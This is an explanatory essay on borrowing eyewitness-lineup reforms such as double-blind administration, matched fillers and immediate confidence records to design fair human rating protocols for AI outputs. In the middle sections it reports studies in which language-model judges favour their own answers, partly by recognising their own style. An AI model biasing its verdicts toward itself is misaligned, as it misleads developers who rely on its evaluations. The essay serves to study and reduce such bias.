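# Using eyewitness procedure reforms to design rating protocols for AI outputs

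## What eyewitness reforms are and how they map onto rating AI outputs

Eyewitness identification reforms are changes to how police ask a witness to pick out the person who committed a crime. Psychologists developed most of them through experiments from the 1970s onward, after finding that the older procedures often produced witnesses who were certain but mistaken. People who rate AI outputs do work that is similar in some ways. They look at an answer, a program or a document and judge whether it is good, and a company uses their judgments to help train a system or decide whether to release it. Some of the police reforms may help these raters too, depending on what each reform does for a witness.

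### The Ronald Cotton case

Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim, looked at a set of police photographs for nearly five minutes before she picked Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy." The police then led her to believe that she had chosen well, and she became more confident. At the trial in 1985 she identified Cotton with confidence, and the jury convicted him largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that every photograph in the set showed a suspect, so the police would not have recognised any choice as a mistake. It also reports that the actual rapist, Bobby Poole, was in neither that set nor the later live lineup.

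Thompson was not lying in court. In 2000 she wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she first saw Cotton's photograph, but the record shows she hesitated. The later reassurance had raised her confidence and changed her memory of how confident she had been at first.

Her case was typical. *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) lists the first 40 people in the United States whom DNA evidence cleared after a conviction, including Cotton. In 36 of the 40 cases, at least one eyewitness had identified the wrong person. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett later studied a larger set of such cases. Wixted and Wells report that he found every mistaken witness was highly confident by the trial, although most had been unsure at the start.

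Thompson's case is an example of contamination, which is any influence on a judgement, or on the confidence in it, that does not come from the judge's own evidence about the question. Her own evidence was her memory of a face, and the officers' approval added nothing to that memory. The approval may still have carried some information, since the police presumably had a reason to suspect Cotton, but the court could hear that reason from the police directly. Once the approval had also made Thompson more certain, the jury was in effect counting the police's reason twice, the second time as if it were part of her memory. The same double counting can happen when a rater scores an answer a little higher because they know it comes from a company's best model.

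### The lineup as an experiment

In a modern lineup, the police show a witness one suspect among several fillers, who are people they know to be innocent. Fillers help reveal when a witness is guessing. If there are five fillers and the suspect doesn't stand out, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect one time in six. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, 11 field studies covering 6,734 police lineups found that witnesses chose the suspect in about 41% of them, nobody in 35%, and a filler in 24%. More than a third of all the choices were therefore known mistakes, which the police could discount. If every face had been a suspect's, as in the photographs Thompson saw, nobody would have noticed these mistakes.

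The suspect may also be innocent. Researchers call such a lineup culprit-absent, and the right response is to choose nobody.

In 1978 the psychologist Gary Wells divided the things that affect a witness's accuracy into two groups. Estimator variables are outside police control, such as the lighting, how long the witness saw the culprit, whether there was a weapon, and how much time passed before the lineup. Police do control system variables, such as who stands in the lineup and what the officer tells the witness beforehand, so reforms address these.

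Wells and a colleague, Luus, supplied the organising idea in 1990 when they proposed that a lineup is an experiment. The police have a hypothesis (number four did it), the officer is the experimenter, the witness is the subject, and the choice of fillers is part of the design. Experimental psychologists already had a long list of ways experiments go wrong, such as experimenters leaking the expected result or designs allowing only one outcome, so they could check police work for each fault. Somebody designing a rating protocol can check it for the same faults.

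Five requirements came out of this work. Wixted and Wells call a lineup that meets all of them pristine:

1. The lineup contains only one suspect, and everybody else in it is a known innocent.
2. The suspect does not stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache, the fillers have moustaches too.
3. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there, so that choosing nobody does not feel like failure.
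4. The procedure is double-blind, meaning that neither the witness nor the officer running it knows which person is the suspect.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence immediately, before anyone can comment on the choice.

All but the one-suspect rule correspond to the four recommendations that Wells and colleagues made in 1998 on behalf of the American Psychology-Law Society. In 2020 the society published an update with nine. The five additions, which a press release on Newswise sets out, mostly concern what happens around the lineup:

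- Interview the witness as soon as possible after the crime, and record the interview on video.
- Write down the reasons for suspecting someone before putting that person in a lineup.
- Use a lineup in preference to a showup, in which the witness sees a single suspect and says yes or no.
- Do not show the same suspect to the same witness twice.
- Record the whole procedure on video, from the instructions to the statement of confidence.

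The update also broadened the old rule on confidence statements, so police should now take one from every witness, including those who do not identify the suspect.

Researchers have also dropped some of their recommendations. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) describes two. Researchers advised officers to warn witnesses that the culprit's appearance might have changed, until experiments showed that the warning produced more false identifications and no more correct ones. They also preferred sequential lineups, which show the faces one at a time, until a large field study found little difference in outcomes. In a 2020 survey by the National Policing Institute, 61% of the 187 American police agencies that replied still used the sequential format. A designer who copies current police practice without checking the research could easily adopt a procedure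 that researchers no longer recommend.

### What a confident identification is worth

For a long time, the usual summary of the research was that a witness's confidence barely predicts accuracy, and several American courts included that view in their jury instructions. This pessimism came partly from the statistic researchers chose, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which was usually low. Jurors instead need to know how likely a defendant is to be guilty when a very confident witness has picked that defendant.

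The confidence–accuracy characteristic (CAC) curve answers that question. Mickes, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, gave it its name. It plots, for each level of confidence $c$, the share of suspect identifications that are correct:

$$\text{accuracy}(c) = \frac{\text{guilty-suspect identifications at } c}{\text{guilty-suspect identifications at } c + \text{innocent-suspect identifications at } c}$$

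The formula excludes filler choices because the police already know they are mistakes and will not charge anyone based on them. The older method, calibration, counts them as errors because it measures whether witnesses who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time, and a witness who picks a filler is wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose 100 witnesses see six-person lineups that include the culprit and another 100 see lineups that do not. Among the witnesses who say they are at least 90% sure, 30 pick the culprit, 2 pick a filler from a culprit-present lineup, and 6 pick somebody from a culprit-absent lineup. For calibration, accuracy is 30 / (30 + 2 + 6), or 79%. The CAC curve counts only picks of the suspect. Since each lineup has six people, only about one of the 6 mistaken picks from culprit-absent lineups would be of the innocent suspect,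 so accuracy is 30 / (30 + 1), or 97%. The CAC figure is higher because it leaves out picks of fillers, which make up about seven of the eight mistakes.

Wixted and Wells collected the experiments that used fair lineups and asked adults for their confidence within five minutes of the choice. Fifteen of them used a scale from 0 to 100. On average across these experiments, suspect identifications made with confidence of 90–100 were correct 97.1% of the time, and those made with confidence of 0–20 were correct 63.7% of the time. Accuracy at high confidence varied little between experiments, from 94.2% to 99.7%, while accuracy at low confidence ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%.

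Most of these studies put the culprit in half of the lineups, so a witness choosing at random would score 50%, and the 63.7% is not much better than guessing. Both the 63.7% and the 97.1% would be lower if fewer lineups contained the culprit. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) discusses an estimate that 65% of the lineups in a Houston police study contained an innocent suspect. If confidence worked in Houston exactly as in the fifteen experiments, then by Bayes' rule the 97.1% would fall to about 95% and the 63.7% to about 49%. The drop can be much larger for AI outputs on hard problems. If only one output in ten were right, a rater's confident yes that was as diagnostic as a witness's confident identification would be correct about 79% of the time.

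The Houston study also shows how fillers can help estimate accuracy when nobody knows whether a particular suspect is guilty. Witnesses there made 72 high-confidence choices of a suspect and 17 of a filler. Each lineup had five fillers, so the 17 choices suggest that an innocent suspect would have drawn about three. Wixted and Wells therefore estimate that 69 of the 72 suspect choices, or 96%, were correct. Designers of AI ratings often have no answer key either for the questions they care about most.

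A witness's confidence is not always a reliable sign of accuracy. *Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging consensus that its value depends on how the police chose the suspect and on how and when they ran the test. High-confidence identifications are much less accurate when the lineup is unfair, and in one recent experiment, *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, high confidence did not predict accuracy at all.

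### From witnesses to raters

A rater is a person who judges the quality or correctness of AI outputs, and the output under test is the one whose quality the rating is meant to measure. Two rating tasks are common. In a comparison, the rater sees a question and two outputs and says which is better, and sometimes by how much. In a single judgement, the rater sees one output, such as a program meant to fix a bug, and scores it or says whether it is correct. Developers use both kinds of rating to train models and to decide whether a new model is an improvement.

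Both tasks resemble the older police practice. A comparison between two models' outputs is like a lineup made up entirely of suspects. If the rater has to pick one, an output wins even when both are wrong, and no choice would expose a guess. A single judgement is like a showup. Both tasks can still be useful, since a rater can be right, as a witness can in a showup. But the 97.1% figure doesn't carry over to a rater who clicks "correct" and reports being certain, because there were no fillers to absorb the errors. The calibration figures are a closer comparison, and they are lower. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, one of the fifteen, witnesses with confidence of 90–100 were right 84.9% of the time when their choices of fillers were counted as errors.

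The parts of a lineup correspond roughly to the parts of a rating task. The counterpart of a filler is a decoy, an output that the designers know to be wrong or inferior and place among the alternatives.

| In a lineup | In a rating task | Does the pairing hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Rater | Yes. Other people act on the verdict of both. |
| Witness's memory of the crime | Rater's own evidence about the question | **Weakly.** A witness remembers an event; a rater reasons about material in front of them. |
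| Suspect | Output under test | Mostly. Each may turn out to be the right choice or the wrong one. |
| Fillers | Alternatives, including decoys | Only where the designers know which alternatives are wrong. |
| Officer who runs the lineup | Staff and the rating interface | Yes. Both can give away the expected answer. |
| Police hypothesis that the suspect is guilty | Developer's hope that the output is good | Yes. Both create a preferred result. |

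The rows about the officer and the hypothesis carry over most easily because they concern outside influences on the judge, which work in much the same way whatever the judge is judging. Software has an advantage over a police officer because it has no facial expression to control. But a web page that labels one answer "new model" gives the same hint to every rater who opens it, whereas a careless officer influences one witness at a time.

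The mapping is weak in the row about memory. Thompson had all her evidence about her attacker before she saw any photographs, so any later rise in her confidence had to come from something else, and her first answer was the best she would ever give. A rater can keep gathering evidence while working. Someone checking a program can run it, look up a function, or think for another hour, and their second verdict may well be better than their first. The police rule that only the initial statement of confidence counts therefore does not transfer directly to raters. A rater's first verdict is still worth recording as a baseline, so that a designer can see what changed the rater's mind.

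The definition of contamination is also harder to apply to AI outputs because, unlike a suspect's face, an output often contains an argument for its own correctness. If a rater checks each step of a proof and finds that it holds, the proof becomes part of the rater's own evidence. A rater who skims the same proof and is impressed by its fluency has been influenced in a way closer to the officer's encouraging remark. Nobody can tell from the text alone which happened, since it is identical in both cases.

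Many estimator variables for the police are system variables for the designer of a rating task. The police cannot give a witness a longer look at the culprit, but a designer can give raters more time, better tools and questions in their own field. Where the raters' evidence is poor, these changes may help more than any refinement of the procedure.

Fingerprint examination is closer to rating AI outputs than eyewitness identification is, because an examiner compares two prints side by side and does not need to remember anything. Quigley-McBride and Blackall acknowledge that difference between fingerprint examination and eyewitness identification but still find several similarities. In both fields, the quality of the original trace limits what anyone can conclude from it, the procedure changes the conclusions, and irrelevant outside information biases examiners much as it biases witnesses.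 The lessons about outside influence therefore do not seem to depend on memory, which is encouraging for their use with raters. Studies of fingerprint examiners have found false-positive rates from under 1% to more than 18%, and because examiners follow no single detailed method, nobody can say how much of that spread comes from the way they worked. An error rate for people rating AI outputs would be just as hard to interpret if each of them worked in their own way.

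## Hiding which model produced an output

A double-blind lineup stops the officer's knowledge from reaching the witness. Detroit police did not use one in a case that resembles a rating task. In 2019, detectives asked Katherine Johnston, who worked in loss prevention, to find a thief among six photographs. She had seen only the security video of the theft, and she held a still from it beside the photographs while she chose. Detective Stevie Posey ran the session, but Detective Donald Bussa, who knew which photograph showed the suspect, stayed in the room. He had already told Johnston that facial recognition software had found somebody. After seven minutes she picked the suspect, Robert Williams.

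Williams sued the city, and the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera wrote an expert report for the lawsuit. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023) lists ten problems with the identification, including a dark image and fillers who probably resembled the thief less than Williams did. Because there were so many problems, we can't tell from this case how much Bussa's presence mattered. We need experiments that change only what the officer knows to measure that.

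### What an informed officer does to a witness

In *Lineup Administrators' Expectations* (Garrioch and Brimacombe, 2001), one student in each of 52 pairs watched a video of a theft. The other student, the interviewer, then showed the witness a photo lineup and asked how confident they were in their choice. The experimenters told some interviewers that the thief was number 3, 5 or 6, and told the rest nothing. The thief was in none of the lineups, so everything the interviewers had heard was false and every witness who chose somebody was wrong. The witnesses' confidence still varied with what their interviewer believed. In an earlier study of 91 pairs, *By George, I Think You've Got It* (Garrioch, 1997), witnesses who picked a lookalike were less confident than those who picked the interviewer's suspect.

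Garrioch and Brimacombe concluded that telling administrators to give no feedback did not prevent these changes in witnesses' confidence. A designer of AI ratings should therefore not rely on asking informed staff to stay neutral. The 80 mock jurors who watched the taped interviews found all the witnesses equally credible, so the altered confidence did no further damage in that experiment. But if a developer uses raters' stated confidence directly, any such change will affect the results.

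An officer who knows which person is the suspect can also change whom the witness picks. In 2009 Greathouse and Kovera varied whether the administrator knew who the suspect was, whether the culprit was present, how the photographs were presented, and whether the instructions were biased. According to Kovera, witnesses who saw all the photographs together after biased instructions picked the suspect more often when the administrator knew who it was. They rejected the lineup about as often either way, so the extra suspect choices apparently came from people who would otherwise have picked a filler.

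An example shows why that shift is so damaging. Suppose 100 witnesses view a six-person lineup containing an innocent suspect, and 40 of them pick someone. An officer who knows which person is the suspect then leads ten of those 40 to pick the suspect instead of a filler.

| Officer | Reject the lineup | Pick a filler | Pick the innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 60 | 33 | 7 |
| Knows the suspect | 60 | 23 | 17 |

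The witnesses make 40 mistakes either way, but with the informed officer, ten mistakes that would have been harmless filler choices are accusations of an innocent suspect instead. This shift also makes the method that Wixted and Wells used to estimate accuracy in Houston unreliable. Dividing the 23 filler choices by the five fillers gives an estimate of about five witnesses picking an innocent suspect, but 17 did.

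In Greathouse and Kovera's experiment, the odds that a suspect identification was right were twice as high when the administrator was blind. Gronlund and colleagues (2015), in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, point out that ratios like this rise whenever witnesses become more reluctant to choose, even if they are no better at telling the guilty from the innocent. This problem probably matters less here, because blinding did not noticeably change how many witnesses rejected the lineup.

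The informed administrators and their witnesses reported no more pressure than people in the blind sessions did, so asking staff or raters whether anyone steered them is a poor check.

Officers who know which lineup member is the suspect can also distort the record of what a witness did. *Improving Eyewitness-Identification Evidence Through Double-Blind Lineup Administration* reports that they are more likely to treat a tentative remark as a positive identification when it concerns the suspect than when it concerns a filler. The same could happen when someone at an AI company who knows which model produced each output has to record a rater's comment, such as "B is maybe a bit better", as a verdict.

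### How strong the evidence is

The largest experiment described here suggests that the effect has limits. Zimmerman, Chorn and colleagues (2017), in *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, tested 313 pairs of administrators and witnesses, using only lineups that did not include the culprit. Administrators who knew the suspect put more pressure on witnesses to choose that person. But they produced more false identifications only when the witness had waited a week instead of half an hour and saw all the photographs together. This may be because people rely more on hints when their own evidence is weak. If the same is true of raters, blinding matters most on hard questions, where a developer has the fewest other ways to check the answer.

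Results from other experiments differ on when the effect appears. Gronlund and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which blinding reduced false identifications from sequential lineups but not from simultaneous ones, the reverse of what Zimmerman's group found. Charman and Quiroz (2016), in *Blind Sequential Lineup Administration Reduces Both False Identifications and Confidence*, also found a benefit with sequential lineups, and they note how little research supports such a popular recommendation. Kovera and Andrew Evelo argue strongly for blinding, but in a 2017 review, as summarised in Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, they call double-blinding the least studied of the eyewitness reforms and say that the size of the effect varies considerably.

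Small samples may explain part of the disagreement. Lindsay and Mah (2021), in *Eyewitness Identification can be Studied in Social Contexts Online with Large Samples*, calculate that an experiment needs 214 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false identifications from 10% to 20%. If Zimmerman's groups were equal in size, the condition that showed the effect had about 39 pairs with an informed administrator and 39 with a blind one.

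Blind administrators can steer witnesses too. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) describes experiments with 77 and 238 witnesses in which an administrator working for the researchers made remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2." The witnesses knew that the administrator had no idea who the suspect was, yet the remarks changed their choices and their confidence. A blind administrator can also pass one witness's opinion to the next. In *A Problem with Double-Blind Photospread Procedures* (Douglass, Smith and Fraser-Thill, 2005), 50 administrators showed photographs to an actor, who chose one with either high or low confidence. The administrators then showed the same photographs to a real witness, and the actor's confidence influenced that witness's choice.

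Gronlund and colleagues think double-blinding owes its status more to its record in medicine and psychology than to lineup experiments, and that seems right. It still seems worth using with raters because it takes so little effort. It also loses no information, since the developer knows which model wrote each output and can consider that after the ratings are in.

### What raters and staff should not know

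Raters should not know which model or version wrote an output, who developed the model, or what result the developer hopes for. If people wrote some of the answers, raters should not know which ones.

Developers can easily reveal what they hope raters will find. If a project is called "launch evaluation", raters can infer that the set probably includes a new model, even if nothing on the page identifies it. Kovera and Evelo distinguish between a witness learning from an officer that the culprit is in the lineup and learning which photograph is the suspect's. Even the first, vaguer hint can do harm. Kovera cites an experiment in which researchers suggested to witnesses that the culprit was there and only afterwards warned them that he might not be. The suggestion made the warning less effective and made witnesses more confident, including those who were wrong. It is safer never to mention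 the new model than to mention it and ask raters to keep an open mind.

Staff should not know which output is under test while they can still affect a rating. That includes anyone who trains raters, answers their questions, settles disagreements or decides which ratings to throw out. Police procedures planned as double-blind have failed because an officer who knew who the suspect was walked in before the end. In a rating project, this might be an engineer from the model team who joins the raters' chat channel to clear up a technical point.

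In practice the blinding takes five steps:

1. Remove names and self-references. Search for the names of models and developers and for phrases such as "as an AI made by". Check what surrounds the text too, such as file names, links, code comments and the author field of a submitted program.
2. Standardise the formatting. Use the same font and layout for every output, and run all programs through the same code formatter. Show each output complete, because the speed at which text appears on the screen can also identify a model.
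3. Randomise the order separately for each rater and each question. If "Answer A" always comes from the same model, raters will form an opinion of A and carry it from one question to the next.
4. Keep the key sealed. Store the list that links outputs to models where nobody working on the ratings can open it, and leave it closed until they have settled every unclear verdict and every exclusion.
5. Automate delivery. Let software assign and display the outputs, so that no informed person has to deal with the raters.

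Khan (2026) took most of these steps in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a study with five language models as judges. Each judge saw the outputs in plain text, under anonymous labels and in a different random order, and the key was stored separately. Khan also warns that requiring plain text may affect how a model expresses an answer, and so bias the comparison. A model that explains things well with tables loses that advantage in plain text. If users will see the layout, a designer can have some people rate correctness from the standardised version and others rate presentation from the original.

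Automation is the easiest step to defend. Lindsay and Mah suggest that running lineups by computer may be the simplest way to make them double-blind, but they expect resistance from experienced officers, who may believe they can help a witness without much risk. Software can still repeat the mistakes a blind officer might make. A pop-up that reads "You have returned to answer B three times" is very close to the remark about Number 2, and displaying earlier raters' scores reveals their opinions.

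### Names and recognisable text

Hiding a model's name reduces bias only to the extent that the name was causing it. The experiments here used language models as judges, so they can show ways a source influences a verdict, but the size of the effect may be quite different in human raters.

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts. Each model then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Claude chose its own posts as best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18.5% when its posts were labeled "Gemini". Across the study, false labels shifted the votes by up to 50 percentage points, but scores for particular qualities by no more than 12. Scores for informativeness changed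 most and scores for conciseness hardly changed, which may mean that a model's reputation has less influence on the answer to a narrow question.

A study of medical answers found almost the opposite. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight language models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. They compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that same answer:

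$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the judge favoured itself. Every judge ranks the same text, so a model gets no credit for writing better answers. For 200 of the questions, the judges ranked the answers twice, once with names hidden and once with names shown. Self-preference was 1.240 positions with names hidden and 0.094 lower with names shown. Most of the bias therefore came through the text. It also persisted when the judges were told not to work out which model had written an answer.

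Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Ansari and colleagues used only true names, which may have added little to what the judges could already infer from the text. Saraf and colleagues also used false names, which pointed to a different model than the text did. Their material was short blog posts, which may differ in little besides the models' reputations. A designer should probably expect names to matter most when the outputs are close in quality.

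A developer can measure how model names affect its own raters by showing the names to one randomly chosen group and hiding them from another. It would need about 390 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in how often raters prefer the new model. Some of the names should be false, as in the blog experiment, to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the writing. The developer should tell those raters afterwards and keep their verdicts out of the main results.

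If a model can be recognised from its text, one remedy is to disguise the text. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried this with five language-model judges in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Each judge compared its own answer to a reading-comprehension question with another model's, and exactly one of the two was correct. Judges that recognised a wrong answer as their own were more likely to prefer it. Replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge worse at recognising it and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The synonyms did not seem to harm the answers, since human raters who looked at 500 examples found the two versions equal in quality. Restyling computer programs had a similar effect, and test cases confirmed that each program still worked the same way.

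Mahbub and Feng then went further by having the judge rewrite its competitor's answer in its own words, so that both answers would sound alike. Self-recognition and self-preference both went up. They attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agreed with once the styles matched. Rewriting can't remove that preference, because changing what an answer claims would change what the raters are supposed to judge.

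Human raters have no answers of their own in the set, so they can't show self-preference in the strict sense. But Lindsay and Mah point out that officers in small towns sometimes know the suspect from earlier encounters, and a rater who uses one AI model every day may know its habits just as well. The rater might recognise an opening phrase the model often uses, or its usual caution about medical advice. Light editing can remove the phrase, but the caution is part of the content and has to stay. Hiding the model also doesn't make a wrong answer less persuasive, and the designer has to address differences in length and polish separately, when choosing the alternatives.

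### Checking whether the blinding worked

Researchers can directly check whether the models' identities stayed hidden by asking raters which model they think wrote each output. This question should come after raters have finished all their ratings, because it prompts them to look for clues.

Suppose raters guess the source of 200 outputs, 100 from each of two models, and get 130 right. Guessing at random would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7:

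$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{30}{7.07} \approx 4.2$$

Chance alone would produce a result this far from 100 less than once in 10,000 tries, so the blinding partly failed. If raters recognised 60 of the outputs and tossed a coin for the other 140, they would get 60 + 70 = 130 right, which suggests they could identify about 30% of the outputs.

The formula assumes that the 200 guesses are independent, but they usually aren't. If ten raters made 20 guesses each, one rater who recognizes a model's style well could supply many of the correct ones. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between guesses by the same rater, $z$ falls to about 3.0. That is still a clear failure, but 115 correct guesses out of 200, which would be significant if the guesses were independent, would no longer be significant.

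A score near 100 doesn't prove that the blinding worked either. If raters got 108 right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 61%. Wrong guesses can also affect ratings. The mislabelled blog posts gained or lost votes because of who the judges thought had written them, so a rater who wrongly thinks an answer comes from the famous model may still mark it up. It is worth recording how sure raters are of each guess, as well as whether they are right.

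Correct guesses can also follow from unbiased ratings. If the new model is better, raters may first judge an answer to be good and then conclude that it came from the new model. To rule out this explanation, the designer can look only at outputs already known to be equal in quality, such as pairs of correct answers to questions with an established solution. If raters can still tell the models apart, they are relying on something other than correctness.

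When the check fails, the designer should first ask raters how they recognised the model. If several mention the same bulleted summary at the end, the designer can remove it from every output and repeat the exercise with new raters, since the original raters already know the clue. If only a few raters can recognise the models, the designer can move them to other work. Keeping the existing data but deleting every rating that came with a correct guess would introduce a new bias. When raters attribute good answers to the new model and bad ones to the old model, this deletes ratings of the new model's best answers and the old model's worst.

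Sometimes no acceptable edit will hide the clue because it is part of the content. The developer should then publish the guessing rate next to the ratings and be suspicious of a narrow win for its own model. For important claims, it should look for evidence that does not depend on a rater's impression, such as whether a program passes its tests.

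## Choosing fair alternatives and allowing raters to reject them all

Blinding keeps raters from learning which output the developer hopes they will like, but they will still choose that output if the alternatives are poor enough. Raters also need a way to reject all the outputs when every one is wrong.

### A choice with no wrong answer

Wixted and Wells compare a lineup containing only suspects to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer. A forced choice between two unverified outputs has the same defect, and the harm it does depends on how often the models are right.

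Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 hard questions, and each is right on 20% of them, independently of the other. Both are wrong on 640 questions, exactly one is right on 320, and both are right on 40. Even a rater who always picks a right answer when there is one has to choose a wrong answer 640 times. If each model were right on 90% of the questions, that would happen only 10 times. Each model wins about half of the comparisons in both cases, so the win rates don't show whether the models are poor or excellent. A developer that trains on the verdicts from the poor pair also rewards whatever made one wrong answer look better than the other in those 640 comparisons.

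When a crime has several suspects, Wixted and Wells recommend giving each one a separate lineup with its own fillers. A designer comparing two models can likewise show each model's output in its own set, with its own decoys, and compare how often raters accept each. This takes more work than a direct comparison and probably isn't worth it for matters of taste, such as which of two accurate summaries reads better. An easier compromise is to keep the direct comparison and add a "neither is acceptable" button, so the designer can at least count the questions on which raters thought both models failed.

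### What unfair alternatives do to confidence

Fillers protect an innocent suspect only if he doesn't stand out among them. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes the case of Uriah Courtney, who received a life sentence for a sexual assault. Two witnesses had told the police that the attacker was a brown-haired white man of about 25 with a goatee. Three of the five fillers were clean-shaven, and Courtney's goatee stood out more than the facial hair of the other two. Both witnesses picked him. The victim said only that he was "most similar" and put her confidence at 60%, but by the trial she was sure. Courtney served eight years before DNA evidence cleared him. The officer who ran the lineup also knew which man was the suspect, so the goatee may not have been the only problem.

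In experiments, this kind of unfairness made confident identifications less accurate. Wixted and Wells reanalysed an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues in which some witnesses saw fair lineups and others saw lineups biased against the innocent suspect. Suspect identifications made at the top of a seven-point confidence scale were right 100% of the time in the fair lineups and 80% of the time in the biased ones. Colloff, Wade and Strange showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, high-confidence identifications were right about 66% of the time. When everyone in the lineup had it, or the experimenters had covered it up on everyone, they were right about 86% of the time. That is still lower than in most experiments with fair lineups, and Wixted and Wells can't explain why.

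Mickes, Flowe and Wixted created the "innocent" suspect by altering the hair colour, skin tone, nose and face shape in a photograph of the culprit. About 70% of the high-confidence identifications were right.

*Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* (Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, 2017), a comment on Wixted and Wells's review, points out that confident witnesses in these experiments were still right much more often than hesitant ones, even in unfair lineups. But the most confident witnesses were less accurate than in fair lineups. A designer with an unfair set of outputs can therefore still use confidence to separate more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones, but shouldn't assume that the most confident verdicts are nearly always right.

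Adding more alternatives doesn't necessarily make a set fairer. Charman, Wells and Joy (2011), in *The Dud Effect*, found that fillers who look nothing like the culprit ("duds") do harm even when witnesses rarely pick them. They showed 110 students a 45-second film of a man planting a bomb on a roof. Some students then saw a lineup of two men who moderately resembled the bomber, and others saw the same two men plus four duds. The bomber was in neither lineup, and the students had to pick somebody. Only two students picked a dud. Among the rest, the duds raised average confidence from 6.6 to 7.9 out of 10, even though every choice was wrong.

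An earlier experiment with lotteries suggests a reason. People holding 39 tickets felt more likely to win against rivals with 31, 2 and 3 tickets than against a single rival with 31, although their real chance was lower (52% instead of 56%). They seem to have compared their tickets with each rival's in turn, and felt further ahead because they had far more than two of the rivals. When the weak rivals held 4 and 8 tickets, the effect disappeared. With faces, Charman and colleagues found evidence for a slightly different explanation, that the duds made the other men look more like the criminal.

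A common quality check includes an obviously bad answer to catch raters who aren't paying attention. If that answer appears next to the output under test, it could make a wrong output look better and make raters more confident in it, so it should go in a separate task. Asking raters to score each output separately probably won't solve the problem. *The dud-alternative effect in memory for associations* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and Higham, 2014) found that duds inflated confidence even when people judged every alternative in a memory test one by one. However, Charman's students had no option to say that the bomber was absent, so the effect may be smaller where raters can reject every output.

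### Matching how the output was selected

Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. The only trial evidence linking him to the attack was the victim's identification. She had helped police make a composite sketch of her attacker, and McAlister became the suspect because he looked like the sketch. The real culprit, a serial rapist, looked strikingly like him. McAlister was exonerated in 2015.

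Wixted and Wells argue that this resemblance was to be expected, because anyone the police find by searching for a face like the one in a good sketch will resemble the culprit, whether he is guilty or not. The same is true of a search based on a security-camera image, which is how Detroit police found Robert Williams, using facial recognition software. If the fillers fit only the witness's verbal description, such as a slim white man in his twenties with short dark hair, the suspect will look much more like the culprit than they do. Wixted and Wells therefore say that if the police found the suspect through a sketch or an image, they should choose fillers who resemble it too.

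An output under test has often already been through a selection process, which makes ordinary wrong answers unfair decoys for it. A developer may generate 16 answers to a question and show raters only the one that an automatic scoring model scores highest, or may have trained the model being tested on the approval of earlier raters.

The size of the advantage is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that all four outputs in a set are wrong, and that raters, unable to see this, pick the most appealing one. The output under test is the most appealing of 16 wrong answers, and the three decoys are wrong answers taken at random. Nineteen answers have then competed for the rater's choice, and 16 of them were on the side of the output under test. The chance that raters pick it is

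$$\frac{16}{16 + 3} \approx 84\%.$$

If each decoy is also the most appealing of 16 wrong answers, the chance falls to 25%, as it should in a set of four. The example assumes that the scoring model ranks answers by appeal as the raters would. The more their rankings differ, the smaller the real advantage will be.

In ratings, decoys must go through the same selection as the output under test. If a scoring model picked the output, the designer should score many wrong answers with the same model and keep the highest-scoring ones. If the output came from a model trained on approval, the decoys should be that model's mistakes. An older model's mistakes may be less polished, which makes them a poor substitute.

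### Building the set

A rating task built on these principles looks like this:

1. Put one output under test in each set.
2. Add three plausible decoys, each with a fault that somebody has confirmed. The decoy might be a program that fails a test, or a summary that misreports its source. An answer that merely looks wrong is unsuitable, because it may turn out to be right.
3. Select the decoys in the same way as the output under test.
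4. Match the length and format.
5. Include some sets in which every output is known to be wrong. These are the counterpart of culprit-absent lineups, and they can also help in estimating the raters' accuracy.
6. Offer the answer "none is acceptable", and tell raters beforehand that in some sets none of the outputs will be.
7. Record every answer, including "none" and choices of decoys.

Colloff and colleagues dealt with the black eye in two ways, and both also work for differences in format. If the output under test ends with a summary table, the designer can give every decoy a table or remove the table from all four outputs. For length, it is safer to choose decoys that are already about as long as the output under test, since padding or cutting an answer can change its quality.

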